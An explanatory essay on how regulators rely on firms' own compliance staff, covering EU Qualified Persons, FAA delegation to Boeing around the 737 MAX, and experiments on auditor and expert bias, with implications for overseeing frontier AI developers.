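# Regulators' Reliance on AI Developers' Own Staff to Judge Safety Compliance

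## Why regulators rely on a firm's own staff

A company that makes tablets in the European Union may not sell a batch until a member of its staff with the legal title of Qualified Person certifies that the batch complies with the law, the product's licence and the EU's manufacturing standards. Under the European Commission's guidance on certification, *Annex 16* (2015), the regulator relies on that certificate, and its inspectors can later ask for the register in which the Qualified Person recorded it.

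Regulators in aviation, finance, animal welfare, medicine and data protection all leave part of the job of checking compliance to in-house officers, who work for a regulated firm and whose duties include judging whether it follows the rules. This is a worry because the firm sets the officer's pay and often wants a particular answer. Governments now have to decide how far to accept the same arrangement from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

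### Three forms of reliance

Under delegated authority, an in-house officer makes official findings in the regulator's name. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs a large scheme of this type. Its current rules, published online in the eCFR's *Organization Designation Authorization* subpart, let a manufacturer form a unit of two or more people who act "on behalf of the Administrator". The unit's members can find that a design complies with the safety rules, and can issue certificates. Boeing's certification staff work under this scheme.

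A statutory officer holds a post that a law or licence requires the firm to fill, with duties set by law. Examples include the Qualified Person in EU medicines manufacturing, named veterinary surgeons in animal research, and data protection officers. The trade article *Will the EU Concept of a Qualified Person spread the World?* reports that every holder of an EU manufacturing authorisation must name at least one Qualified Person, and that EU directives prescribe the education and experience required. A Qualified Person certifies for the company, whereas an FAA unit member certifies for the state. The European Parliament approved new medicines rules in November 2026, according to Euronews' *European Parliament approves new EU medicines rules. What happens next?* (2026). *EU Reaches Landmark on Reform of Pharmaceutical Legislation* reports that the rules keep the Qualified Person, with the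 conditions for qualifying now in an annex. The new rules will apply from 2028, according to the timeline in the EMA's *Reform of the EU pharmaceutical legislation*.

Some firms also keep internal teams that no law requires, and the regulator sees those teams' findings only if the firm chooses to share them. The criminologist John Braithwaite (1982) describes a case at the drug maker SmithKline in *Enforced Self-Regulation*. In 1979 the company's own examination found contaminants in two nasal sprays, and SmithKline told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it was recalling 1.2 million bottles. Executives complained that the FDA's subsequent press release gave the impression that the agency had found the problem and forced the recall. Such treatment gives a firm some reason to keep later findings to itself.

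### What the regulator gains

Saving money is the reason officials give most bluntly. In March 2019 Daniel Elwell, acting head of the FAA, told a Senate hearing that the agency would need 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion a year, or $180,000 per employee, to do the work of the industry's designees, according to the Associated Press' *FAA defends its reliance on aircraft makers to certify jets* (2019). Elwell was defending the practice after two Boeing crashes, and his figure was for replacing every designee at once, which is about the most expensive alternative anyone could propose. Still, the saving is real, and legislators like it. Six months before the hearing, Congress had passed a law encouraging fuller use of the designee system (AIN, 2019).

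An older reason is the expertise of a firm's staff. According to *Statement of Daniel K. Elwell*, delegation in some form goes back to the 1920s in American aviation. When the aircraft industry expanded quickly in the 1950s, the government began to delegate to whole companies as well as to individuals. The FAA's *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005) attributes that step to the agency's limited resources and the manufacturers' existing experience and knowledge.

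Braithwaite's evidence on depth and access comes from the drug industry. At one Australian plant, three inspectors from the American parent company arrived unannounced twice a year and usually stayed for over a week. The government's health department sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew the date. The company therefore spent at least thirty times as many inspector-days on the plant as the state did. Company inspectors can also get more information from staff. One executive told Braithwaite that his firm instructed its staff to answer only the questions an FDA inspector asked and to volunteer nothing, whereas the firm's own compliance staff could ask anyone anything. Companies can also test their staff covertly. One quality manager suspected that his laboratory staff, who were used to seeing full-strength results, would dismiss a low reading as an error and record 100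 percent. He slipped understrength samples into the run to see who would catch them, which government inspectors had no legal power to do.

Braithwaite and a colleague drew on interviews with more than 200 senior executives at fifty multinational companies, along with many officials. An obvious weakness of this evidence is that executives have every reason to speak well of their own inspectors. The Australian plant also belonged to what Braithwaite called one of the more reputable companies. But the executive's account of coaching his staff against the FDA is easy to believe, because it does not flatter his firm.

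Speed matters most where someone must make the judgement many times a day. American coal mines must have a miner examine the air, the roof supports and the conveyors in the three hours before each shift. No inspectorate could send someone to every section of every mine that often.

This pattern only partly fits frontier AI developers. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number of firms building frontier systems in the United States at five to ten, and describes the government as short of both technical expertise and regulatory capacity. The shortage of expertise is a reason to rely on company staff, but the small number of firms weakens the cost argument. Twenty inspectors for each of ten firms, at the FAA's $180,000 per inspector, would cost $36 million a year. Even if AI specialists cost ten times as much, the total would be a fifth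 of Elwell's figure. So if regulators need the developers' staff, it is mainly because those people understand the systems and can see inside the company.

### What the regulator gives up

A regulator that relies on a firm's own staff sees less of the work directly. Three unions representing the FAA's certification employees, PASS, NATCA and AFSCME, objected to a reorganisation that would cut the share of certification resources going into direct involvement in projects from about 40 percent to 15 percent. Their paper *Aircraft Certification “Transformation”* (2019) predicts profound effects on safety. The unions were also defending their members' jobs, which is a reason to give the prediction somewhat less weight, but the percentages are still a good enough measure of the planned reduction.

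A regulator may also have to agree not to ask for a firm's internal findings so that staff will report problems candidly to management. Since 1978 the FDA has required each drug-testing laboratory to keep a quality assurance unit, an internal team that checks studies for fraud and sloppy records. Industry argued that if FDA officials could read the unit's findings, the unit would write for the FDA and stop being frank with management. The FDA gave way. According to Braithwaite, its inspectors check that the unit has a working system but, as a matter of policy, do not ask what problems it found.

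Braithwaite treats firms' lack of willingness to comply as the fundamental weakness of voluntary schemes. A firm may be better able than the state to find its own violations but not want to correct them. He expected a voluntary programme to stop violations that cost the firm money or cost nothing to fix, and even some profitable ones if tolerating them would erode employees' commitment to the rules. He thought managers would commonly ignore advice to correct other violations.

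The two main alternatives, auditors and government inspectors, have defects of their own. An auditor tests a firm's records and controls against a standard. Internal auditors report to the board instead of to management, but the firm still employs them. Third-party auditors come from an outside organisation, but the firm usually chooses and pays that organisation, so a conflict of interest remains, and outsiders know less about where to look. Government inspectors avoid these conflicts of interest, but they are generalists on short visits, and there are few of them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission inspected 5.5 percent of the securities dealers it supervised directly in 1969, whereas the dealers' own trade association had inspected 45 percent of its members the year before. In practice regulators mix the methods. For example, a Qualified Person may rely on a third party's audit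 of a supplier, but must ensure that someone has assessed and approved the audit report in writing. Braithwaite himself wanted to keep government inspection for firms too small to afford an independent compliance unit, and some of it for large firms so that their units stayed alert.

### The levers of independence

An independence safeguard is a rule that limits the employer's power to influence an in-house officer's judgement. Safeguards act on seven levers.

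1. Who appoints the officer. An employer with a free choice can pick someone agreeable. American aircraft makers select the members of their certification units, but since January 2022 the FAA has had to approve each new member, under the U.S. Code's *Approval of organization designation authorization unit members*.
2. Who pays and promotes the officer. Braithwaite wanted the head of compliance to decide an inspector's bonus, and not the chief executive of the subsidiary under inspection.
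3. Who can dismiss the officer. Some individual FAA designees hold their authority through a job with a particular firm. It lapses when the job ends, according to the FAA's *Certificate Letter of Authority* (2025), so a firm can remove a public power by sacking the person who holds it.
4. What the officer may stop. A Qualified Person who withholds a signature keeps the batch off the market. An officer without such a power can only advise.
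5. To whom the officer reports. When a drug is scarce and customers threaten to go elsewhere, the marketing manager leans on quality control to pass a doubtful batch. Some American drug companies therefore let only the president overrule the quality control director, and only in writing. Braithwaite thought few presidents would take that personal risk for the sake of one batch.
6. What personal liability the officer bears. Braithwaite called this the best guarantee of all, and proposed making it a crime for a compliance director to leave an uncorrected violation unreported.
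7. Who checks the officer's work. A back-check is a second inspection, in which the regulator or someone acting for it tests whether the first was accurate.

The table applies the levers to five real posts. "Regulator" covers anything the regulator or the law decides, and "employer" covers anything left to the firm. The aviation column follows current US law, including a section, reproduced on CustomsMobile, that has FAA advisers monitor unit members at certain manufacturers. The three columns on the right follow Braithwaite's account of American practice in 1982.

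| Lever | Aircraft certification unit member | EU Qualified Person | Laboratory quality assurance unit | Coal-mine pre-shift examiner | Drug-company quality control director |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Delegated authority | Statutory officer | Statutory officer | Statutory officer | Voluntary |
| Appointment | Both: firm selects, FAA approves | Employer, within legal qualifications | Employer | Employer | Employer |
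| Pay and promotion | Employer | Employer | Employer | Employer | Employer |
| Dismissal | Both: firm can end the job, FAA can rescind approval | Employer | Employer | Employer | Employer |
| Power to stop | Regulator: FAA-approved manual sets the powers | Regulator: no sale without a certificate | None: the unit reports | Regulator: duty to post a danger sign | Employer: can reject a batch unless the president overrules |
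| Reporting line | Employer, in a structure the FAA approves | Employer, with a register open to inspectors | Regulator: reports must go to the study director and management | Both: a mine official, and a book open to inspectors | Employer: the president |
| Personal liability | Regulator: loss of approval | Regulator: personal duties in the rules | Falls on the company | Regulator: prosecution possible, none known | Employer: internal discipline |
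| Checks on the work | Both | Both | Regulator, without routine access to findings | Regulator | Both |

Pay is the only item that the employer controls in every column. American law deals with it only indirectly, by banning some kinds of undue pressure, meaning an employer's attempts to change an officer's finding by threat, reward or persistence. Under the U.S. Code's *Interference with the duties of organization designation authorization unit members*, supervisors at makers of transport category airplanes, the class that includes airliners, face civil penalties if they interfere with a unit member's work. The Code defines interference as blatant or egregious conduct, such as harassment and threats, or as giving the member other duties that conflict with the official ones. A manager who quietly denies a promotion to an engineer who won't change a finding would be hard to penalize under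 either part of that definition.

Employers can also put pressure on compliance staff in ways beyond the seven levers. Braithwaite expected managers who lost control of the reporting line to use the compliance team's budget instead, and those who lost control of the budget to use travel approvals and office space. He still thought internal compliance could work. He had seen compliance groups in drug companies win arguments against executives who put profit ahead of safety, and he judged that control over promotion and budgets mattered far more than the petty pressures that would remain.

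A regulator could in principle take every power over the officer for itself. The officer would then be a government inspector working at the firm, and the regulator would be paying for expertise it had hoped to get from the firm's own staff. The regulator therefore has to decide which powers it must hold before it can rely on the officer's findings.

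## How employment affects professional judgement

An employer can distort an in-house officer's findings in two ways. An officer who sees a problem may weigh the personal consequences of reporting it and keep quiet. An officer may also fail to see the problem because working for the firm has changed how they interpret the evidence. Penalties and job protection affect the first officer's decision, but they may do little to correct the judgement of an officer who sincerely believes that the product is safe.

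### The decision to report

Suppose an officer has found a violation that management would like to leave out of the record. The officer reports it if

r × L < d × P + C

r is the chance that the employer retaliates and L is what the officer would then lose, so r × L is the expected loss from reporting. On the other side, d is the chance that someone discovers the silence, P is the personal penalty for it, and C is the weight of conscience and professional standing, expressed in money. C is not multiplied by d because a bad conscience would trouble the officer even if nobody found out.

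The numbers in this example are invented. An engineer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that her employer will push her out if she reports, and that she would then lose $400,000 before finding an equivalent job, so reporting has an expected cost of $120,000. If she stays silent, she sees a 5 percent chance of being found out and losing $500,000 in fines and lost career, an expected cost of $25,000. She values the harm to her conscience and standing from staying silent at another $60,000. Silence therefore costs her $85,000, less than reporting, so she stays silent. The table changes one term at a time.

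| Change (all figures invented) | Cost of reporting | Cost of silence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $120,000 | $85,000 | Silent |
| Dismissal protection cuts the chance of retaliation from 30% to 20% | $80,000 | $85,000 | Reports |
| Guaranteed severance pay cuts the loss from $400,000 to $250,000 | $75,000 | $85,000 | Reports |
| Back-checks raise the chance of discovery from 5% to 15% | $120,000 | $135,000 | Reports |
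| The penalty doubles to $1 million | $120,000 | $110,000 | Silent |
| A stronger professional code raises conscience and standing from $60,000 to $100,000 | $120,000 | $125,000 | Reports |

The starting figures were chosen to put the engineer close to the line between reporting and staying silent, so the results in the last column prove nothing by themselves. But in real cases too, the effect of a penalty depends on its size multiplied by the chance of discovery. Doubling the penalty adds only $25,000 to the expected cost of silence when that chance is 5 percent, but $75,000 when it is 15 percent. This weakens Braithwaite's case for personal liability, because an officer who reasons like the engineer would give almost no weight to a threat with no known prosecutions behind it, like the one facing coal-mine examiners, however heavy the sentence. Owning shares in the employer adds a reason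 to stay silent, since a damaging report may lower their price even if nobody retaliates.

A safeguard can also increase the pressure it was meant to reduce. *Internal audit reporting lines fraud risk decomposition* (Rose, 2010) describes an experiment with 172 experienced internal auditors. They felt more personally threatened by reporting a high risk of fraud directly to the audit committee, the part of the board that oversees the accounts, than by reporting it to management. This led them to lower their ratings of the risk. Reporting to the board is meant to free auditors from management, but these auditors apparently expected to suffer for it.

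Real people may also be more likely to stay silent than the condition implies. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) point out that an auditor who objects disappoints daily colleagues and loses income at once, while the penalty for going along is uncertain and distant. People choosing between a sure loss and a gamble on a larger one tend to gamble. So where retaliation is almost certain, some officers will keep quiet even though reporting would leave them better off on average.

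### Bias that the officer cannot see

The discussion so far assumes that the officer knows something is wrong. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) tested in three experiments whether people who work for one side can judge impartially when they try to.

The first involved 139 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms, with five years' experience on average. Each read five accounting problems to which the standards gave no clear answer. Half read that the company had hired them, and the other half that they were working for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounting 29 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for those working for the investor. The gap was a little over a third of a standard deviation, even though the auditors were only reading about an imaginary client. Their own valuations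 differed in the same direction, but the difference was not statistically significant.

All the auditors in this study had recently moved from Arthur Andersen, the firm that collapsed after the Enron scandal, and the consent form they signed was titled "Auditor independence and bias". Both facts should have made them more alert to bias, so the gap might well be wider in ordinary work. But the researchers deliberately chose borderline problems, so the result is weak evidence about clear violations.

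In the second experiment, the researchers divided 112 volunteers into groups of four, each with a buyer, a seller and an agent for either side. Everyone read the same file on a company for sale, and the agents advised their buyer or seller on the price. Each agent then gave the experimenter a private valuation. To reward accuracy, the researchers paid agents a $3 bonus if their valuation was within $3 million of the figure chosen by eight professors of accounting and finance, which was $14 million. On average, the sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The gap is about 1.2 standard deviations, which is very large for an experiment of this kind.

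How the agents were paid made no significant difference to these private figures. Some received a flat $9, some shared in their principal's gains, and some had to hope that their principal would reward them with future business. Agents on the flat fee leaned towards their principal even though they gained nothing by it. If the same holds at work, abolishing compliance officers' bonuses would not be enough to make them impartial. But there were fewer than twenty agents in each pay group, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of pay.

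The agents realised that their role had influenced them, but they were badly wrong about how much. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered their valuations by $130,000 on average, but their valuations were $4.2 million below the professors'. The agents also could not tell whether their own valuations were accurate. When the researchers offered them a bet on their accuracy, those who were right were no more likely to take it than those who were wrong.

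A third experiment, with another 112 people and a flat fee for every agent, varied how well agent and principal knew each other. Sellers' agents privately estimated $16.5 million and buyers' agents $11.3 million. Agents who never met their principals erred in the principal's favour by $1.4 million, and the others by $3.5 million, but this difference could be due to chance.

The experiments show that bias can survive a small reward for accuracy, but they leave open how much of it a large reward would remove. The $3 accuracy bonus was trivial beside a salary, and every agent could earn it, so there was no comparison group without it. The researchers also concede that agents may have kept their private figures close to their public ones to be consistent, and that no participant risked punishment for fraud.

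None of the three experiments tested disclosure, a popular remedy for conflicts of interest. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues cite other research suggesting that advisers may feel freer to give biased advice once the recipient knows about the conflict, and that recipients struggle to discount advice even when they know it is biased. Disclosure would add little for in-house officers, because the regulator already knows who pays them.

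### Experts for hire

Courtrooms are a good place to test for the same bias because opposing sides hire experts to judge the same facts. For *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files for risk. They led some to believe that the prosecution had hired them, and others that the defence had. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores, by up to 0.85 of a standard deviation. This is stronger evidence than the valuation game because the participants were working professionals who thought the case was real. Murrie cautioned in the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* that not every expert in the study showed the bias.

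The effect also depends on how much room the task leaves for judgement. Murrie's team found it more clearly on a test of psychopathic traits that relies on the clinician's judgement than on a more standardised checklist. Two other psychologists, McAuliff and Arter, asked 100 experts to review a police interview with an alleged child victim. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed* reports that the experts favoured the side that had hired them only when the interview had no blatant flaws, although its headline states the opposite. When the interview was plainly bad, experts on both sides focused on its faults. The hiring side did not significantly change their ratings of the interview's quality or the child's accuracy in either case.

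Newer work is even more mixed. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, gave 159 psychologists and students a deliberately ambiguous abuse case. Whether participants worked for the defence, the victim's lawyer or the court did not significantly affect how credible they rated the allegation. It did affect which evidence they considered most important, though this result only just reached statistical significance. A structured method, in which participants scored each piece of evidence against rival explanations, did not help. Otzipka and Volbert also report that two earlier teams tried to induce the bias with the same materials, and that one succeeded and the other failed.

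An older experiment of this kind has replicated better. In 1995, Babcock and colleagues found that people who knew which side of a lawsuit they were on read the facts in their own favour, and so settled less often. Hippel and Hoeppner repeated the experiment in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (2019) and got largely the same results.

The bias seems real, but there is no single estimate of its size, and it is probably smaller where the rules are precise or the fault is obvious. The finding on selected evidence, if it holds, should worry regulators more than the size of the effect suggests, because a regulator that relies on an officer's file mostly sees the evidence the officer thought worth including.

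Some of what looks like bias may predate the job. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 forensic psychologists about death penalty cases. About 9 percent would work for the defence but never for the prosecution, and on average they opposed the death penalty more strongly than colleagues who would work for any side. None would work for the prosecution but refuse the defence. People who already share a company's view of its risks may likewise be more likely to apply to be its safety officers and to be appointed, and protecting them from dismissal would not change that view.

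### One small concession at a time

Moore, Tetlock and colleagues call the way such bias builds up "moral seduction". Their article is theoretical and draws on earlier research rather than a new experiment. In their example, an auditor accepts a practice at the edge of what the rules allow. The next year the client goes slightly beyond the rules, and objecting would mean admitting that the first decision was doubtful. In the third year the auditor approves a clear violation and hopes that the client will fix it. By the fourth, the auditor and client are covering up what they have done.

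The auditor in this story is biased at first and later becomes calculating. The reporting condition does not account for an officer in the same position, who has already approved a violation and cannot report it without reporting herself. If coming forward would cost the hypothetical engineer half of her $500,000 penalty, her cost of reporting would rise from $120,000 to $370,000. A heavier penalty would then discourage reporting, because each extra $100,000 would add $50,000 to the cost of reporting and only $5,000 to the cost of silence. A regulator that imposes severe personal liability therefore has a reason to be lenient with officers who correct their own past findings.

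### What penalties and protection leave in place

An officer who does not see a violation never weighs reporting it against staying silent. Even if the regulator doubles the penalty or forbids dismissal, this officer will still sign in good faith. Rules against undue pressure have the same limit, because a biased officer's supervisor has no need to interfere.

Unconscious bias is also hard to prove. In hearings in 2000, the US Securities and Exchange Commission looked for an email or memo showing that consulting work had corrupted an audit, and the accounting industry replied that there was no evidence of a single tainted audit. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues argue that the search was misconceived, because an auditor who is unaware of the bias has no corrupt intention to write down.

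Asking the officers whether their employment biases their judgement is not much use either. FM magazine's *Internal auditors' job satisfaction higher with incentive pay, survey finds* (2014) reports on a survey of 1,600 internal auditors in North America. About half of the chief audit executives received bonuses tied to profit or revenue, and the survey concluded that such bonuses did not compromise objectivity. But the agents in the valuation experiments greatly underestimated their own bias. *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment* reports that forensic evaluators see more bias in their colleagues than in themselves and name willpower as a cure.

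Penalties can help against bias, since a frightened officer may look harder or ask for a second opinion. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues think this works when the scrutiny is quick and comes from people whose expertise the auditor respects and whose opinion the auditor cannot guess. But an in-house officer usually knows what the boss hopes to hear and tends to find reasons for it.

Their main proposals for outside auditors go further. A client would hire an audit firm for a fixed term of perhaps five years, could not fire it during that term, and would then have to switch firms. The audit staff could not take jobs with the client. Little of this transfers to in-house officers, who already work for the company they assess and cannot change employers every five years. A ban on dismissal during a fixed term does transfer, but it mostly addresses calculation.

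They also propose that auditors make their own assessment instead of approving the client's. That would suit in-house officers too, but the 2010 experiment gives some reason to doubt that it would work. Half of the auditors had to produce their own valuation before they saw the company's figures, and the order made no significant difference. A more promising approach is for someone with no stake in the answer to re-examine the same evidence, as inspectors did in a field trial with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

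### The case for trusting professionals

The evidence for bias is compatible with much honest work. In the first valuation experiment, auditors who thought the company had hired them still rejected its accounting 71 percent of the time. Professional norms are presumably part of the reason. The Institute of Internal Auditors' code of ethics, quoted in FM magazine's *“Pervasive” pressure challenges internal audit's objectivity*, requires members to disclose any material fact whose omission might distort a report. An officer who takes that duty seriously has a large C, and has colleagues outside the firm whose respect is worth keeping.

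The other traditional answer is that concern for its reputation should make an accounting firm resist pressure, since a firm with many clients has more to lose from one exposed fraud than from one lost account. Fox School's *A balancing act* describes research in which auditors resigned rather than compromise their independence for an influential client. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues concede that researchers disagree about whether consulting fees bias audits, and that there is only indirect evidence that a client's power to hire and fire makes audits worse. Against the reputation argument, they say that an individual partner's career can depend on a single client even when the firm's survival does not.

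That reply applies more strongly to in-house officers, who depend on a single employer. An audit firm that drops a client loses part of its income, but an officer who resigns loses a whole salary. Unless the law requires someone to tell the regulator why the officer left, the employer can then appoint a more agreeable successor.

The best evidence in favour of in-house checking comes from studies of internal audit. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) lists research that links internal audit to stronger internal controls and better fraud prevention, but accepts that senior management can capture the auditors. *Internal Audit Quality and Financial Reporting Quality* (Abbott, Daugherty and colleagues, 2016) found that internal auditors improve a company's financial reporting only when they are both competent and independent.

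Abbott and colleagues surveyed 189 chief internal auditors at large American companies about the 2009 financial year. They measured competence by the average hourly cost of the audit team. They measured independence by asking how much influence the board's audit committee had over the team compared with management. They also considered whether the company used the team to train future managers, since trainees might be reluctant to upset managers they could later work for. They then compared the answers with abnormal accruals, a standard sign that a company may be manipulating its reported profits.

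An earlier study had added scores for competence and independence and found mixed results. Adding them implies that a brilliant team can make up for a lack of independence, but Abbott and colleagues argue that each quality needs the other to be effective. Suppose each is scored from 0 to 1. A team with 0.9 for competence and 0.1 for independence has the same total as a team with 0.5 for each, but if the scores are multiplied, the first team gets 0.09 and the second 0.25. This matters for AI because expertise is the main reason to rely on developers' staff. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) defend scepticism about companies "checking their own homework". If the two qualities multiply, even outstanding expertise would not answer that scepticism.

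The study found a correlation, so some of the effect may run the other way. A board that cares about honest accounts will probably pay for good auditors and protect them, and also discourage creative accounting. A regulator that wants to test for independence can still learn from how the study measured it. In earlier work by some of the same researchers, 96 percent of chief internal auditors agreed that they reported to the audit committee. Asking about reporting lines therefore does not separate independent teams from the rest, so Abbott and colleagues asked who had the greater influence over the team in practice.

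## Staff who certify in the regulator's name: Boeing

Boeing runs the largest certification unit in American aviation, with about 1,500 members in 2019. Two of its 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. The investigations that followed produced internal emails, staff surveys and hundreds of interviews, which together form an unusually full record of how a manufacturer's employees behave when they hold a regulator's powers.

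### How an employee makes an FAA finding

The manufacturer has to show that an aircraft complies with the safety rules, and the FAA has to find that it does. For a new or modified design, delegation divides that work roughly as follows:

1. Boeing writes certification plans, which set out how it will show that the design meets each rule.
2. The FAA decides which plans and findings to keep for its own engineers, and delegates the rest to Boeing's unit.
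3. Boeing's engineers carry out the tests and analyses.
4. A unit member examines the results and, if they are good enough, makes an official finding that the design complies. The member must act independently of Boeing while doing so.
5. The FAA reviews the unit's work, with most attention to the riskiest parts, and issues a type certificate, which approves the design.

Every aircraft built to that design then needs its own airworthiness certificate before it can fly passengers. An inspector or a unit member can issue one after confirming that the finished aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to operate.

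Members often have other duties at the company, and can end up checking their own work. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021), Richard Kucera, a former engineer at the engine maker GE Aviation, said he had to prepare engines for tests and also conduct those tests for the FAA.

The FAA meant to delegate well-understood or low-risk work and keep new and safety-critical designs for itself. Delegation grew well beyond that, according to the House Transportation Committee's report *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification activities for their own aircraft. On the 737 MAX, the FAA originally delegated 28 of 87 tasks. By November 2016, four months before it approved the design, it had delegated 79 of 91.

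These counts give equal weight to trivial and vital tasks, so a high percentage doesn't prove that the FAA delegated the wrong work. But a review team that the FAA commissioned after the crashes found that the agency had first kept, and later delegated, safety documents on the software involved in both crashes.

### How Boeing came to choose the officers

Before 2005 the FAA appointed its "designated engineering representatives" one by one. Some were independent consultants and others worked for manufacturers, but each dealt regularly with a contact at the FAA who oversaw the work. In 2005 the FAA created Organization Designation Authorization, under which it authorises the company instead. A company with enough experience could appoint its own "unit members", the staff who act for the FAA, with very little FAA involvement. Boeing received its authorisation in 2009.

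Representatives inside Boeing had always drawn a Boeing salary, so they already had a conflict of interest, but the change removed two checks on it. The company now chose the representatives, and its managers and advisers, rather than the representatives, handled most contact with the FAA's specialists. The FAA had wanted this, partly because its specialists were spending too much time on the representatives' inquiries.

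A former Boeing safety engineer who worked under both systems told the *Seattle Times* that representatives used to know they would "lose our livelihood" if they did not decide as the FAA would. The engineer thought this check had gone. The FAA could still remove a member from the role, but it did so rarely and slowly. In one case under the older system, it became concerned about a representative's work in 1997 but did not end his authority until 2001.

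The FAA had few engineers to oversee Boeing. The review team counted 24, only six of them senior, in the office that supervised the company. That was about one engineer for every 62 unit members. The same engineers also had to do the certification work that the FAA had kept.

In 2015, well before the crashes, Boeing agreed to pay $12 million to settle a group of FAA enforcement cases. According to the House Transportation Committee, investigators in those cases had found that unit staff who were supposed to represent the FAA were representing Boeing instead. The settlement required the holders of the unit's two top posts to stop advocating for the company.

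### What the unit knew about the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it unstable in some situations. To correct this, Boeing added flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, MCAS could repeatedly push the nose down when there was no need to.

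The House Transportation Committee found several occasions when Boeing's authorised representatives (as unit members were then called) knew something important about the aircraft and did not tell the FAA.

In 2013 Boeing staff worried that if they presented MCAS as a new function, there might be "a greater certification and training impact". At a meeting, they decided to keep using the name inside the company but to describe the software to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, and an authorised representative approved. Boeing's lawyer later told the committee that staff at the meeting had only agreed to keep the name, but he left out the part of the record about how to describe the software externally.

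In 2016 a test pilot had trouble controlling the aircraft's trim because MCAS kept activating. A representative asked whether airline pilots could counteract it. Boeing reviewed the question, made minor adjustments and concluded that there was "No real requirement violation". Another time, a representative asked what MCAS would do if the sensor gave false readings, and colleagues largely dismissed the concern. The FAA heard about neither exchange. In the later crashes, false sensor readings caused MCAS to activate repeatedly, and the pilots were unable to counteract it.

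Several representatives also knew about a simulator test in which one of Boeing's own pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake. The pilot judged the result catastrophic. The test should have cast doubt on Boeing's assumptions about how fast airline pilots would react. None of these representatives told the FAA about it between 2015 and 2018, because no rule specifically required them to.

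The last case concerned an alert that tells pilots when the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors disagree. In 2017 a representative learned that the alert did not work on most 737 MAX aircraft. Boeing kept delivering them without telling its customers or the FAA. The alert was not critical to safety, but it was part of the approved design, so it should have worked on every aircraft delivered.

In most of these cases, Boeing's representatives had the necessary expertise. Years before the first crash, they saw problems that the FAA did not, which is what a regulator hopes to gain from in-house officers. At least two of them spoke up, but only inside the company. They had no duty to pass on a concern that fell short of a violation, so they faced no penalty for not telling the FAA. A representative who had raised the matter with colleagues and received a reasonable-sounding answer could also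 have a clear conscience. The committee's evidence does not settle whether any of them also feared for their jobs.

A duty to report serious doubts and a direct way to reach an FAA engineer might have helped here. Heavier penalties for false findings would not have, since nobody needed to make one.

It is harder to say whether the reports would have prevented the crashes. The committee's Democratic staff, who wrote its report, thought that FAA specialists with full details of MCAS would probably have recognised the danger. But the FAA's test pilots already knew that Boeing had redesigned MCAS in March 2016 to give it more power over the aircraft, because the change affected tests in which they took part, and they did not tell other FAA offices. Boeing did not update its certification plans either, so the FAA office that supervised the company found out only after the first crash. An email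 about repeated activation could easily have failed to reach the right people in the same way. The ten-second test would have been harder to ignore, because it contradicted an assumption in the safety analysis.

### Pressure on the unit

In November 2016, when certification of the 737 MAX was at its busiest, Boeing surveyed the members of its unit. A whistleblower later gave the results to the House Transportation Committee. Of the more than 520 members who took part, 39 percent said they had experienced what they saw as undue pressure, and four-fifths of that group had experienced it more than once. About 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

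Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, told the committee that 97 percent of respondents understood the process for reporting undue pressure. That is compatible with the other figures, because people can understand a procedure and still be afraid to use it.

The 39 percent may include people whose managers never tried to change a finding, since respondents named heavy workloads, tight schedules and confusion over their dual role among the causes of pressure. The survey also covered staff on a range of airliners, as Bloomberg reported, so it does not measure pressure on the 737 MAX in particular. If the unit was as large in 2016 as in 2019, only about a third of its members answered. Those with a grievance may have been more likely to respond, and frightened members less likely. Even if nobody who stayed out of the survey had felt any pressure, some 200 people had, or about one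 member in seven.

Pressure on unit members apparently continued after the first crash. The FAA proposed a $1.07 million penalty over Boeing's South Carolina plant, which builds the 787. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the agency alleged that Boeing had unduly pressured or interfered with unit members between September 2018 and May 2019. It also alleged that members of two units had reported for 20 months to managers whom the FAA had not approved for that role.

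### What Congress took back

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law in December 2020. It reversed part of the 2005 change by requiring FAA approval of new members and direct contact between members and FAA advisers. The Act also bars the FAA from delegating work on safety-critical design features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will behave, which seems to address almost exactly the problem that the ten-second test revealed.

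Besides creating the penalties for interference, the Act extended whistleblower protection to manufacturers' employees and ordered a review of the FAA's staffing and an expert review of Boeing's unit. The FAA missed the September 2021 deadline for the staffing review. The lapse was serious because an adviser with too many people to supervise can't restore the contact that representatives had with the agency before 2005.

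Congress left members' pay and promotion in Boeing's hands.

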